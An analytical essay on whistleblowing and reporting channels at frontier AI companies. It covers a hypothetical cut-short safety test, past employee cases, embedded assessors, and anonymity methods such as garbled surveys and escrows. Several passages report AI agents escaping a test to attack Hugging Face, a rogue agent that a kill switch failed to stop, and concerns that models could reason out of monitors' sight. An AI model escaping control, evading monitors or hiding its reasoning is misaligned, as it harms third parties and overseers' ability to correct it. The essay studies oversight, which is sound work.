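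The argument about trade secrets is convincing, because a company can describe who receives a complaint about a model without revealing anything about the model. Whether publication makes channels better is less certain, since a company could respond to public criticism by improving only the document. AIWI accepts that its levels measure only transparency and that a company with a poor policy could score well. It therefore wants companies to reach level 2, where outsiders could see whether people use a channel and what happens afterwards to those who do.

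There is little evidence so far about what staff think of these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and concluded that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using official channels. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI's open call does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower support group may be warier than their colleagues, so these answers show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

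AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It cites a finding that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their companies. AIWI also reports that three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had tried to report internally, so internal reporters would probably make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than reporting externally. The difference between the two figures may mean that internal reporting carries some extra risk, but they cover different groups of people and can't be used to measure it.

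### Would an ombudsperson add anything?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have an organisational ombudsperson. One of the unpublished policies could provide for one, but a company would have little reason to hide it, since staff need to know about an ombudsperson to use one.

OpenAI's Compliance team and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both take formal reports, so an employee can't use either to talk through a half-formed worry without starting a process. She has to find a colleague she trusts.

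The evaluator would find such a conversation useful before she wrote anything. At OpenAI, she would want to know whether to describe the stopped test as misconduct or as a safety concern, because the deadlines depend on that choice. At Anthropic, she would want to know which framework covered her test and which executive was least involved in the decision to release the model. An ombudsperson could get these answers without mentioning her.

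AIWI offers a partial substitute from outside the companies. Its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The employee and AIWI choose the experts together. The evaluator could ask whether it is normal to skip the last stage of a three-stage capability test. The expert could describe common practice but could not look at her company's test plan or ask an executive about it.

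### Outside assessors and internal auditors

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would work with the company as "embedded assessors", examining how it evaluates and manages risks. OpenAI did not present the programme as a reporting channel, but employees might feel able to confide in the assessors, who know the subject and do not work for OpenAI.

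The terms make that difficult. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. If the evaluator were not on the approved list, OpenAI would learn of her approach before she had explained her concern. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

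OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. Some control is reasonable, because an assessor who could question anyone about anything would soon learn many trade secrets. But the company could protect those secrets by binding assessors to confidentiality, without finding out which employees had approached the assessors.

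Staff may also be cautious about outsiders after that autumn's dismissals. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The company and the researchers still disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

An older proposal would have concerns go to someone inside the company but outside its executives' control. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that AI developers should adopt internal audit, a standard practice in banks and other large companies. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett suggested that they could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

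Such an office could help the evaluator a lot. Auditors could request the test plan and logs, compare them with the safety framework's requirements, and tell the directors what they found. They would not need the agreement of the executive who approved the release. An investigator at OpenAI, by contrast, has to settle the outcome of a misconduct case with a manager. If the auditors kept hearing about shortened tests, they could audit the whole testing process without waiting for another complaint. A report to the auditors could also put the company on notice.

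Auditors could establish that the plan listed three stages and that the team ran two, but they would need a technical expert to tell them whether the third stage mattered. Ordinary audits take weeks or months, so a developer would need a faster audit procedure for complaints about an imminent release. The auditors would also have to keep records, which could identify the evaluator.

Auditors who report to the board can still be pressured. An AI developer that adopted Schuett's proposal could reduce this risk by requiring the audit committee to approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of internal audit.

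## What has happened when AI employees raised concerns?

Most of the AI employees whose safety concerns have become public worked at OpenAI, and most had left or were about to leave by the time outsiders heard from them. OpenAI usually accepts that they raised a concern, but it disputes that it ignored them or punished them for speaking.

### Cases from 2022 to 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve risky releases in advance. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. The public learned of this more than a year later, when a former OpenAI employee told the press and Microsoft then confirmed his account. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan raised the case in a 2024 letter to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman.

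In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, told the company that he had found a way round the safety filters of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its products. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, but deleted it when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He wrote to members of Congress and, in March 2024, to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, complaining that Microsoft's image tool still produced violent and sexual pictures. Both companies said his method did not get past their filters. Within days of the March letter becoming public, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had criticised. He had been reporting internally for three months by then, so the publicity probably did more to prompt the change than his internal reports.

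Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for keeping advanced AI safe. He wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and he shared it with board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, reported in The Information that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they were alleged to have leaked.

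Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it fired him rather than warning him. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, the official reason was a different document, a set of ideas that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers six months earlier after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–2028, although his team's public mission already gave that date. It also called him unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received the document. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

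If Aschenbrenner could prove that the remark about the memo was made, it would be strong evidence that the memo was a "contributing factor" in his dismissal. But he would first need a law that protected the memo. California's section 1102.5 might not, since weak security is not necessarily illegal, but the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would if Congress passed it.

The closest public match to the evaluator's stopped test came a month later, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. According to Press Herald (2024), company leaders kept to the May launch date despite employees' concerns about the timetable, and sped through the safety tests. The employees complained that the launch date had determined when testing ended. Sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had nine days for the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had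 been stressful for its teams. Nobody has shown that longer testing would have found a danger.

Fortune also reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff. A senior executive can settle such arguments faster than a formal channel can. But the executive is also responsible for releasing products, and researchers have no obvious way to appeal her decision. The GPT-4o dispute reached the press in July, two months after the model's public release.

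### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article that draws on the messages. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

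The employees seem to have been right about the monitoring. Constantin reports that in late October, OpenAI said it had replayed the events and its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This was the company's own test, and its engineers knew by then what to look for. The two employees may also have had different safeguards in mind. Still, the replay suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI more than a day to intervene.

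A hotline might not have helped these employees, because they had already written to people with the authority to act. The executives understood the request but put the schedule first, so a reviewer applying OpenAI's current policy might have closed the matter. The employees needed someone with no stake in the release date to review the executives' decision.

OpenAI did not tell Congress about its employees' emails. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a letter on 10 August asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses, and said in September that neither company had been open enough, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). In October, he and nineteen colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the employees' warnings, which the lawmakers had learned about from the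 newspaper.

### A petition and a resignation

Some employees bypassed the reporting channels. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development so that safety research could catch up. In early September, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying he did not want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself. Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed slowing down.

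That was a much faster response than the two OpenAI employees got. But Coxon resigned days after an outside report on the Hugging Face attack, and the executives were responding to the resignation, the report and the petition. They also endorsed a general idea, which was easier than holding back a particular model would have been.

### What the three dismissed researchers had raised

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak worked on safety, and Balesni and Wang worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend.

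They had been trying to preserve a way of checking what models are doing. A reasoning model works through a problem in a written scratchpad, called its chain of thought, which researchers can read for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. The three worried that new designs would let models do more of this reasoning where researchers couldn't read it. In August, Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to pursue such designs. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

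OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak also told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made him its technical contact. METR's staff and Greenblatt, a contractor, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak may have influenced the terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI has not said so.

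### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings.

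OpenAI said at first that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. On 9 October it called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

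The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting work and never removed it, though she asked it to when she no longer needed it. In September 2026 she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to. If Wang's account is right, colleagues who make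 a similar mistake now have a reason not to report it.

### Was the stated reason a pretext?

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, finds it suspicious that OpenAI gave three people three weak reasons at the same hour. This is only slight evidence of a pretext, since the three may have broken different rules, and an inquiry into one leak can turn up unrelated misconduct. The lack of anything in writing is more troubling, because the researchers cannot answer an accusation they have not seen. They also describe a rumour inside the company about a memo shared at board level, and say nobody ever raised it with them.

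OpenAI has a reasonable case for caution. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and investigators can't check what a suspect shared in messages that delete themselves. OpenAI may also be unable to describe the information without revealing it. But it could still tell the three researchers privately which policy each had broken and when.

The Signal messages might help settle the question. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this use but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. OpenAI's explanation would be much less credible if many of his colleagues used them to talk to outsiders and kept their jobs, and much more credible if OpenAI had warned him to stop.

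Koch and two co-writers, who support whistleblowers, complain in their commentary that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly sharing it. OpenAI would presumably answer that it had agreed to share certain information through certain channels, and that the three employees it dismissed went beyond that. Whether they did depends on what the rules were in August and September, which the two sides also dispute.

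In a letter of 29 October, Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. Casar also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

A retaliation claim would be uncertain even if the researchers could prove that the stated reason was a pretext. California law can protect internal reports like Balesni's talk with a board member, but he would have to show that he reasonably suspected a violation of the law or a danger that meets SB 53's definition. A proposal about future model designs might not describe either one. His conversations with Greenblatt would not count as protected reports, because Greenblatt didn't work for OpenAI or the government.

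California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, not the dismissals. He called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. The claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, so a court could decide the case without considering why OpenAI dismissed anyone. The state may still want to see what employees told their managers before July.

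### What the researchers' letter asks for

The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, do not ask for their jobs back, or for a review of the dismissals. They make three recommendations:

1. Keep the public commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and do not use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat from it.
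2. Keep frontier models monitorable, and do not go ahead with developments that make them harder to monitor.
3. Reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The third would take the least work, since the company only needs to write the rules down.

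Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they followed the working norms of the time. OpenAI says its policies were clear. An employee outside the dispute cannot tell which account is true, and would be wise to assume the stricter version.

That caution affects internal reporting too. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether her stopped test matters before she accuses anyone, and the person best able to tell her may be a researcher at another organisation whom she already talks to for work. Asking him may break a rule she has never seen, but if she doesn't ask, she either files a weaker report or decides that she is probably wrong and files nothing. The leak inquiry adds another risk, because an employer that searches her phone for evidence of leaks may also find out whom she has consulted about her concern.

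Unclear rules also make it easier for a company to punish an employee for raising concerns without admitting it. Anyone who works closely with outsiders will eventually say something that a strict reader of the rules could object to. The company can then dismiss the employee for that conversation, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have overlooked the same conversation by a colleague who had raised no concerns. Nobody outside can tell in Aschenbrenner's case either.

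Anthropic has been more specific. When it agreed in October to give METR "employee-like access", it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. An Anthropic employee with Balesni's worries would be frustrated that the subject he most wanted to discuss is an exception, but he would know that before he spoke.

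Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he is in dispute with the company, and he doesn't say how many colleagues told him this. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang warns that the three were not the first and may not be the last.

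### David Robinson's account of OpenAI's safety culture

David Robinson led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and left after more than three years. In October 2026 he argued in The Atlantic that the company's safety culture was broken, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He mainly objects that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, citing the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He thinks AI companies should hire safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, where designers add backup systems so that no single failure causes a disaster.

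OpenAI releases models in stages and learns from how people use them, an approach it calls iterative deployment, because it believes no laboratory can foresee every problem. This works as long as the failures are small enough to recover from. Robinson replies that a loss of control might be irreversible, in which case no one could apply what they learned from it.

Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but that the speed of work at OpenAI made this next to impossible. His complaint, that the whole company moves too fast, would also have been hard to put through a reporting channel. A compliance officer can check whether a test had three stages, but can do little with a report that names no particular decision or broken rule. This is one senior employee's judgement, though his job gave him a wider view of the company than most researchers have.

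### Talking to the embedded assessors

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff became its first embedded assessors.

Mowshowitz reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to staff who are not on an approved list, and that it also accepted limits on what it can publish. Apollo can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

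Suppose the evaluator is on the approved list and tells Apollo that her managers stopped the test. If Apollo has access to the test records, it can confirm her account and publish without citing her. If not, it has to ask OpenAI to attest that the test stopped early, which would reveal that somebody had talked. OpenAI can fairly reply that an assessor should not publish one employee's claim unchecked, since the employee may be mistaken. The rule also protects the evaluator from being identified by her own words in a public report, since only a few people could have been the source.

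The assessors might not be interested in her concern anyway, because a shortened cyberattack test fits none of their projects well. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce will check the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Mowshowitz points out that no assessor is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though he considers this check the main purpose of such a programme.

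The three dismissed researchers see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalls that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, and none of his colleagues could explain why the auditors had to. According to an NPR report carried by MPR News, OpenAI argues that the field has no standards yet and says that assessors can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. She may well be right, but that access does not give employees someone to whom they can report concerns.

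### How far do staff trust the channels?

In the AI Whistleblower Initiative's interviews and survey, staff described confusion and wariness about internal channels. The interviews and survey took place before the October dismissals, so they cannot show whether trust has fallen since.

Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for slower AI development, which suggests that disagreeing with the industry's direction did not then feel very dangerous. This tempers the gloomier accounts. But the signatories acted with hundreds of colleagues and accused nobody, whereas the evaluator would be alone, or one of a few, and would be complaining about a decision by her own managers.

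### Reports that stay inside

If an evaluator asks her manager to restart a safety test that was cut short, and the manager does so that afternoon, people outside the company are unlikely to hear of it. She has no reason to call a journalist, and the company couldn't announce that its channel had worked without admitting that managers had cut the test short. Public cases therefore come mostly from reports that failed, or from people who had already lost their jobs and risked less by talking.

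The failure rate cannbe calculated from the number of failures alone. OpenAI may have settled hundreds of concerns well since 2024, or very few, and it has published no figures on this. The concentration of cases at OpenAI also does not show that its competitors treat their staff better, because OpenAI has attracted more press attention than most of them, and a company whose employees are too frightened to speak would also have no public cases.

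## Can a member of a small technical team report anonymously?

An anonymous channel hides a reporter's name, but in a small team the content of her report may still identify her. Suppose only three people saw managers stop the evaluator's test, and she objected in a meeting at the time. Compliance later receives an anonymous report about the test and asks the managers to explain. They assume one of the three wrote it, and they think she is four times as likely to have done so as either colleague. On those assumptions, the chance that she wrote it is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or two thirds.

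Each colleague has a one-in-six chance of being the author. If the managers punish the evaluator on suspicion, there is a one-in-three chance that they will punish someone who reported nothing. The evaluator became the main suspect because she objected openly, so anyone who may later want to report anonymously has a reason to keep quiet in meetings.

The result depends heavily on how many people could have written the report. If twenty people had known about the stopped test, the chance that she wrote it would be 4/23, or 17 per cent. If the report mentions a conversation that only she and one colleague heard, the chance rises to 4/5, or 80 per cent. Timing can also help identify the reporter. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) warn in *Information Escrows* that a professor who sees his department's count of complaints rise just after he has harassed someone may guess who complained.

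*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2014), by the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel, gives the example of police officers on patrol. Only an officer's partner sees what he does, so an anonymous complaint has one possible author. The paper cites two studies by Kaplan and colleagues in which stronger guarantees of anonymity did not make people more willing to report. The economists believe this is because so few people usually know about the misconduct. Another possible reason is that people expect the company to do nothing, which anonymity would not change.

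### What a third-party hotline hides

Many companies pay an outside supplier to run their hotline. Like OpenAI's Integrity Line, such a hotline can hide a report's metadata (such as the network address it came from) from the employer and carry messages in both directions. The reporter typically receives a case number and password, and logs in later to answer an investigator's questions.

These features don't change the contents of the report, and the follow-up questions can make the reporter easier to identify. If the investigator asks whether she was in the room when the test stopped, her answer may rule out one of the three suspects. She can decline to answer, but then he has less information to investigate.

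The supplier also cannot control the employer's computers. An employee who opens the hotline's web page on her work laptop may leave a record on the company network, so she should use her own phone and internet connection.

### Recording some "no" answers as "yes"

Garbled reporting protects people by making the records unreliable evidence against any one of them. Suppose an AI company asks its 1,000 technical staff whether, in the past six months, anyone has cut short a safety test they worked on. The survey software records every "yes" as "yes" and changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20 per cent.

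If 100 people answer "yes" and 900 answer "no", the software changes about 180 of the "no" answers and records about 280 "yes" answers in total. Let *p* be the share of staff who answer "yes" and *f* the chance that the software flips a "no". Then:

- Share recorded as "yes" = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28
- Chance that a recorded "yes" is true = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*] = 0.10 / 0.28, or about 36 per cent
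- True rate = (recorded share − *f*) / (1 − *f*) = (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10

If somebody leaks the records, a "yes" beside the evaluator's name is more likely to be false than true. The company still learns that one person in ten answered "yes", because it knows how many false answers to expect. The last formula gives only the share of people who chose to answer "yes", so it understates the problem if some are still too frightened to do so.

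The 36 per cent figure applies when the managers have no other information about the evaluator. If they already thought it two-thirds likely that the evaluator would complain, a recorded "yes" would raise their estimate to 91 per cent. Garbling therefore gives little protection to an employee who has already objected openly.

The method also needs a large group. In a team of three, the software might by chance record no "yes" answers, and the formula would then give an estimated true rate of minus 25 per cent.

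The statistical idea dates from 1965, when Warner proposed letting people randomise their own answers. A respondent might roll a die in private, say "yes" on a one or a two, and otherwise tell the truth. But frightened people often ignore the die and say "no", and if enough of them do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. When software changes the answers, respondents can't undo the protection this way, but they have to trust whoever runs the software.

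### The garment-factory experiment

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). Interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

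The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to answer through a system that changed 20 per cent of "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers told the second group that the system would record at least one answer in five as "yes", so nobody who said "yes" would be the only one. The researchers also tried two other ways to encourage reporting. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor.

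| | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threats** | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| **Physical harassment** | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| **Sexual harassment** | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

Neither friendly conversation nor leaving out the team and supervisor clearly increased reporting. Garbling worked better, which is surprising because leaving out identifying details is the usual way to make a survey anonymous. However, the interviewers had called the workers on numbers supplied by their employer, so even workers who did not name their team could not be sure they were anonymous.

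The explanation of garbling also assured workers that it was safe to report, and that assurance alone might have encouraged them. To check this, Boudreau and colleagues asked everyone a fourth sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the garbling group were no more likely to answer "yes" to it, which suggests that they had responded to the garbling itself. The researchers accept that this is not conclusive and suggest another trial in which the system has to record only one answer in 100 as "yes".

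Nobody verified the workers' answers, and the researchers assumed that no worker invented harassment. That assumption is plausible in a survey where a complaint carried stigma and managers received only totals, but less plausible if a "yes" could block a rival's promotion. One interviewer also failed to follow the garbling procedure, so the researchers had to discard 101 interviews. AI researchers would probably find the arithmetic easier than the garment workers did, but they would have the same reason to worry about such mistakes.

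An AI company could use a garbled survey to find out how common a problem is, such as pressure on staff to shorten tests or leave concerns out of written reports. If the rate rose sharply before a launch, the board could order a review without knowing who had answered "yes". But the board could not learn from the survey that a particular test lacked its third stage.

### When the company's response reveals the report

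A company can also expose a reporter by acting on her report. If reviewers re-examine a test only after someone reports it, managers who learn that their test is under review will know that someone reported it.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse this problem as a game with three players. In the evaluator's case, these are head office, which can intervene; her manager, who may misbehave; and the evaluator, who sees what he does. The manager can't see her report, but he can see whether head office intervenes, and he can threaten in advance to punish her if it does. If head office intervenes only after a report, he never has to carry out the threat, because she stays silent and head office does nothing. When head office receives no reports, it can't tell whether managers are behaving well or staff are afraid.

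The proposed solution is for head office to intervene sometimes even without a report, so that an intervention no longer proves that the evaluator reported. Threatening retaliation also becomes less attractive to the manager, since he will sometimes have to punish an evaluator who kept quiet.

In the model, the evaluator's willingness to report depends on the ratio of head office's intervention rate after a report to its rate without one. Head office should therefore first lower the ratio until people start to report, and then raise both rates while keeping the ratio the same. A company might begin by checking 20 per cent of the tests that staff report and 10 per cent of the rest, and later raise these shares to 80 and 40 per cent.

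An AI company could hardly justify ignoring some reports to reduce unnecessary checks when a report might concern a dangerous release. It could instead check every reported test and add random checks of the others. Suppose its staff run 100 tests a year and report ten of them. If reviewers check those ten and a random 18 of the other 90, only 36 per cent of the 28 checks follow a report. The arithmetic and the limitation are the same as in the survey. A manager who knows that he cut a test short will be quicker to suspect a report.

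Random checks suit the evaluator's concern better than a survey because they can lead someone to restart her test. Reviewers would need to ask the same questions every time, such as whether the log matches the test plan. If they asked one manager only about the third stage, he would know that someone had mentioned it. The checks would also have to be routine before she reported, because if they began the next day, people would realise that a report had prompted them.

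The model includes malicious employees who report honest managers. A false report about a test takes the company a few hours to check or, at worst, leads to an unnecessary rerun. Boudreau and colleagues similarly argue that garbled reports can justify sending a manager on a training course but not dismissing him. Their experiment covered only the first step of the rule, getting people to complain, and they left the second step, increasing enforcement, to future research.

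### Waiting for a second report

An escrow lets an employee report without having to come forward alone. An intermediary holds her report and passes it on only if other reports match it. Ayres and Unkovic proposed escrows mainly for sexual harassment, where the first person to accuse a harasser often faces attacks on her credibility and later accusers find it easier to speak. They think that corporate whistleblowers could use them too. An escrow works as follows:

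1. The intermediary confirms that the reporter belongs to the organisation and stores her report with her name.
2. The report identifies its subject, such as a particular manager, and has a trigger, which is the number of reports that must match before the intermediary releases any of them.
3. The intermediary compares each new report with the ones it already holds.
4. When enough reports match, the intermediary sends them together, with the reporters' names, to an authority specified in advance.
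5. Until then, it keeps them secret. A reporter may ask it to release hers alone at any time, but Ayres and Unkovic would not let her withdraw it for the first year or two.

The last rule deters people from filing a report just to see whether someone else has. The secrecy also makes matching reports more credible, because the second reporter doesn't know about the first report and so can't be copying it. That argument is weaker in a small technical team, whose members have probably discussed the stopped test with each other.

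*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which each reporter chooses her own trigger, the number of reports, including hers, that must be released together. Suppose three people report the same executive, with triggers of two, three and five. The escrow releases nothing, because no group of these reports is large enough to meet every member's trigger. If a fourth person then reports with a trigger of three, the escrow releases the reports with triggers of two, three and three, because together they meet all three triggers. It keeps the report with a trigger of five secret.

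Callisto, an escrow for reporting sexual assault at universities, uses a trigger of two. By 2018, thirteen universities with more than 100,000 students between them had adopted it. Arun and colleagues relay Callisto's results that students who visited its site were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and that the average delay before reporting fell from eleven months to four. But those who visited may already have been more inclined to report, so the comparison does not show how much difference the escrow made.

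An escrow is useless if only one person knows about a problem, because no second report can arrive. It does little better in the evaluator's team of three. If each of her two colleagues has a one-in-four chance of filing a report, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75², or 44 per cent. Her report would probably stay locked away while the company released the model, and even if a colleague did file, the match might come too late for Monday's launch.

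The garment-factory data suggest the same problem. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that, among teams with at least one worker who reported sexual harassment under garbling, only 8 per cent had a second worker who did. The figures were 14 per cent for physical harassment and 17 per cent for threats. An escrow would probably find matches more often than this, because the estimates are based on about seven workers per team, while whole teams averaged 53.

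An escrow could even reduce the number of concerns that reach anyone, if people who would have reported alone instead deposit a report and wait for a match. Ayres and Unkovic consider this one of the main objections to their proposal, so they let a reporter go ahead alone. They also point out that an employer would not know about reports waiting in an independent escrow and so might avoid liability for failing to respond. An unmatched report from the evaluator would therefore not put her company on notice.

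The intermediary holds the information that an accused executive would want. Arun and colleagues would use cryptography to split each report among several independent organisations, so that no minority of them could read it. An executive might also file a false report against himself to find out whether it matched a real one. The proposed system discourages this by giving the authority the name of everyone whose report matches, including his. To stop anyone drawing conclusions from the timing of registrations or reports, Arun and colleagues advise companies to register every employee on joining and have the escrow file dummy reports at random times.

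Matching reports are a better reason to open an investigation than to punish anyone. In a preliminary theoretical paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) model a system that adds up accusations to judge whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence. They find that witness reports can become almost uninformative if conviction brings severe punishment.

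Escrows suit conduct that several people encounter separately, such as an executive pressing one team after another to shorten its tests. Each evaluator might think her case was isolated until the reports matched. Escrows could also help staff who object to a company-wide policy. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone who accuses an employer may want 50 or even 500 others to join the accusation, which is impossible in a team of three but realistic for something like the July 2026 petition.

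### What an investigator needs to know

The evaluator could stay anonymous among hundreds of colleagues by writing only that some of the company's safety tests end too early. An investigator could do almost nothing with a report that vague. If she writes that managers stopped the third stage of a named test last Thursday afternoon, the investigator could check it within an hour, but only three people could have written it. Two-way messages would let her start with the vague version and add detail later, though each detail would still make her easier to identify.

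She can partly avoid this dilemma by directing the investigator to documents rather than describing what she saw. Perhaps 60 people have access to the test plan and the log. If she asks him to compare the two, he may be able to prove without a witness that the test ended early. Even if the managers still thought her four times as likely as anyone else to have reported it, their estimate of the chance that she did would fall from two thirds to 4/63, or about 6 per cent. This won't work if the important evidence is a remark that someone made in a meeting. The company's computers may also record who opened the files that week, which could reduce the number of suspects.

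The investigator can protect her further by requesting the plans and logs for every recent test, but that takes longer, and she has only a week before the release. A confidential report may therefore serve her better than an anonymous one. An investigator who knows her name can interview all three members of the team in the same way and avoid repeating a phrase that only she would use.

A team member who has already objected in a meeting may gain little from reporting anonymously. A dated report with her name on it would also help her if she later had to prove retaliation.

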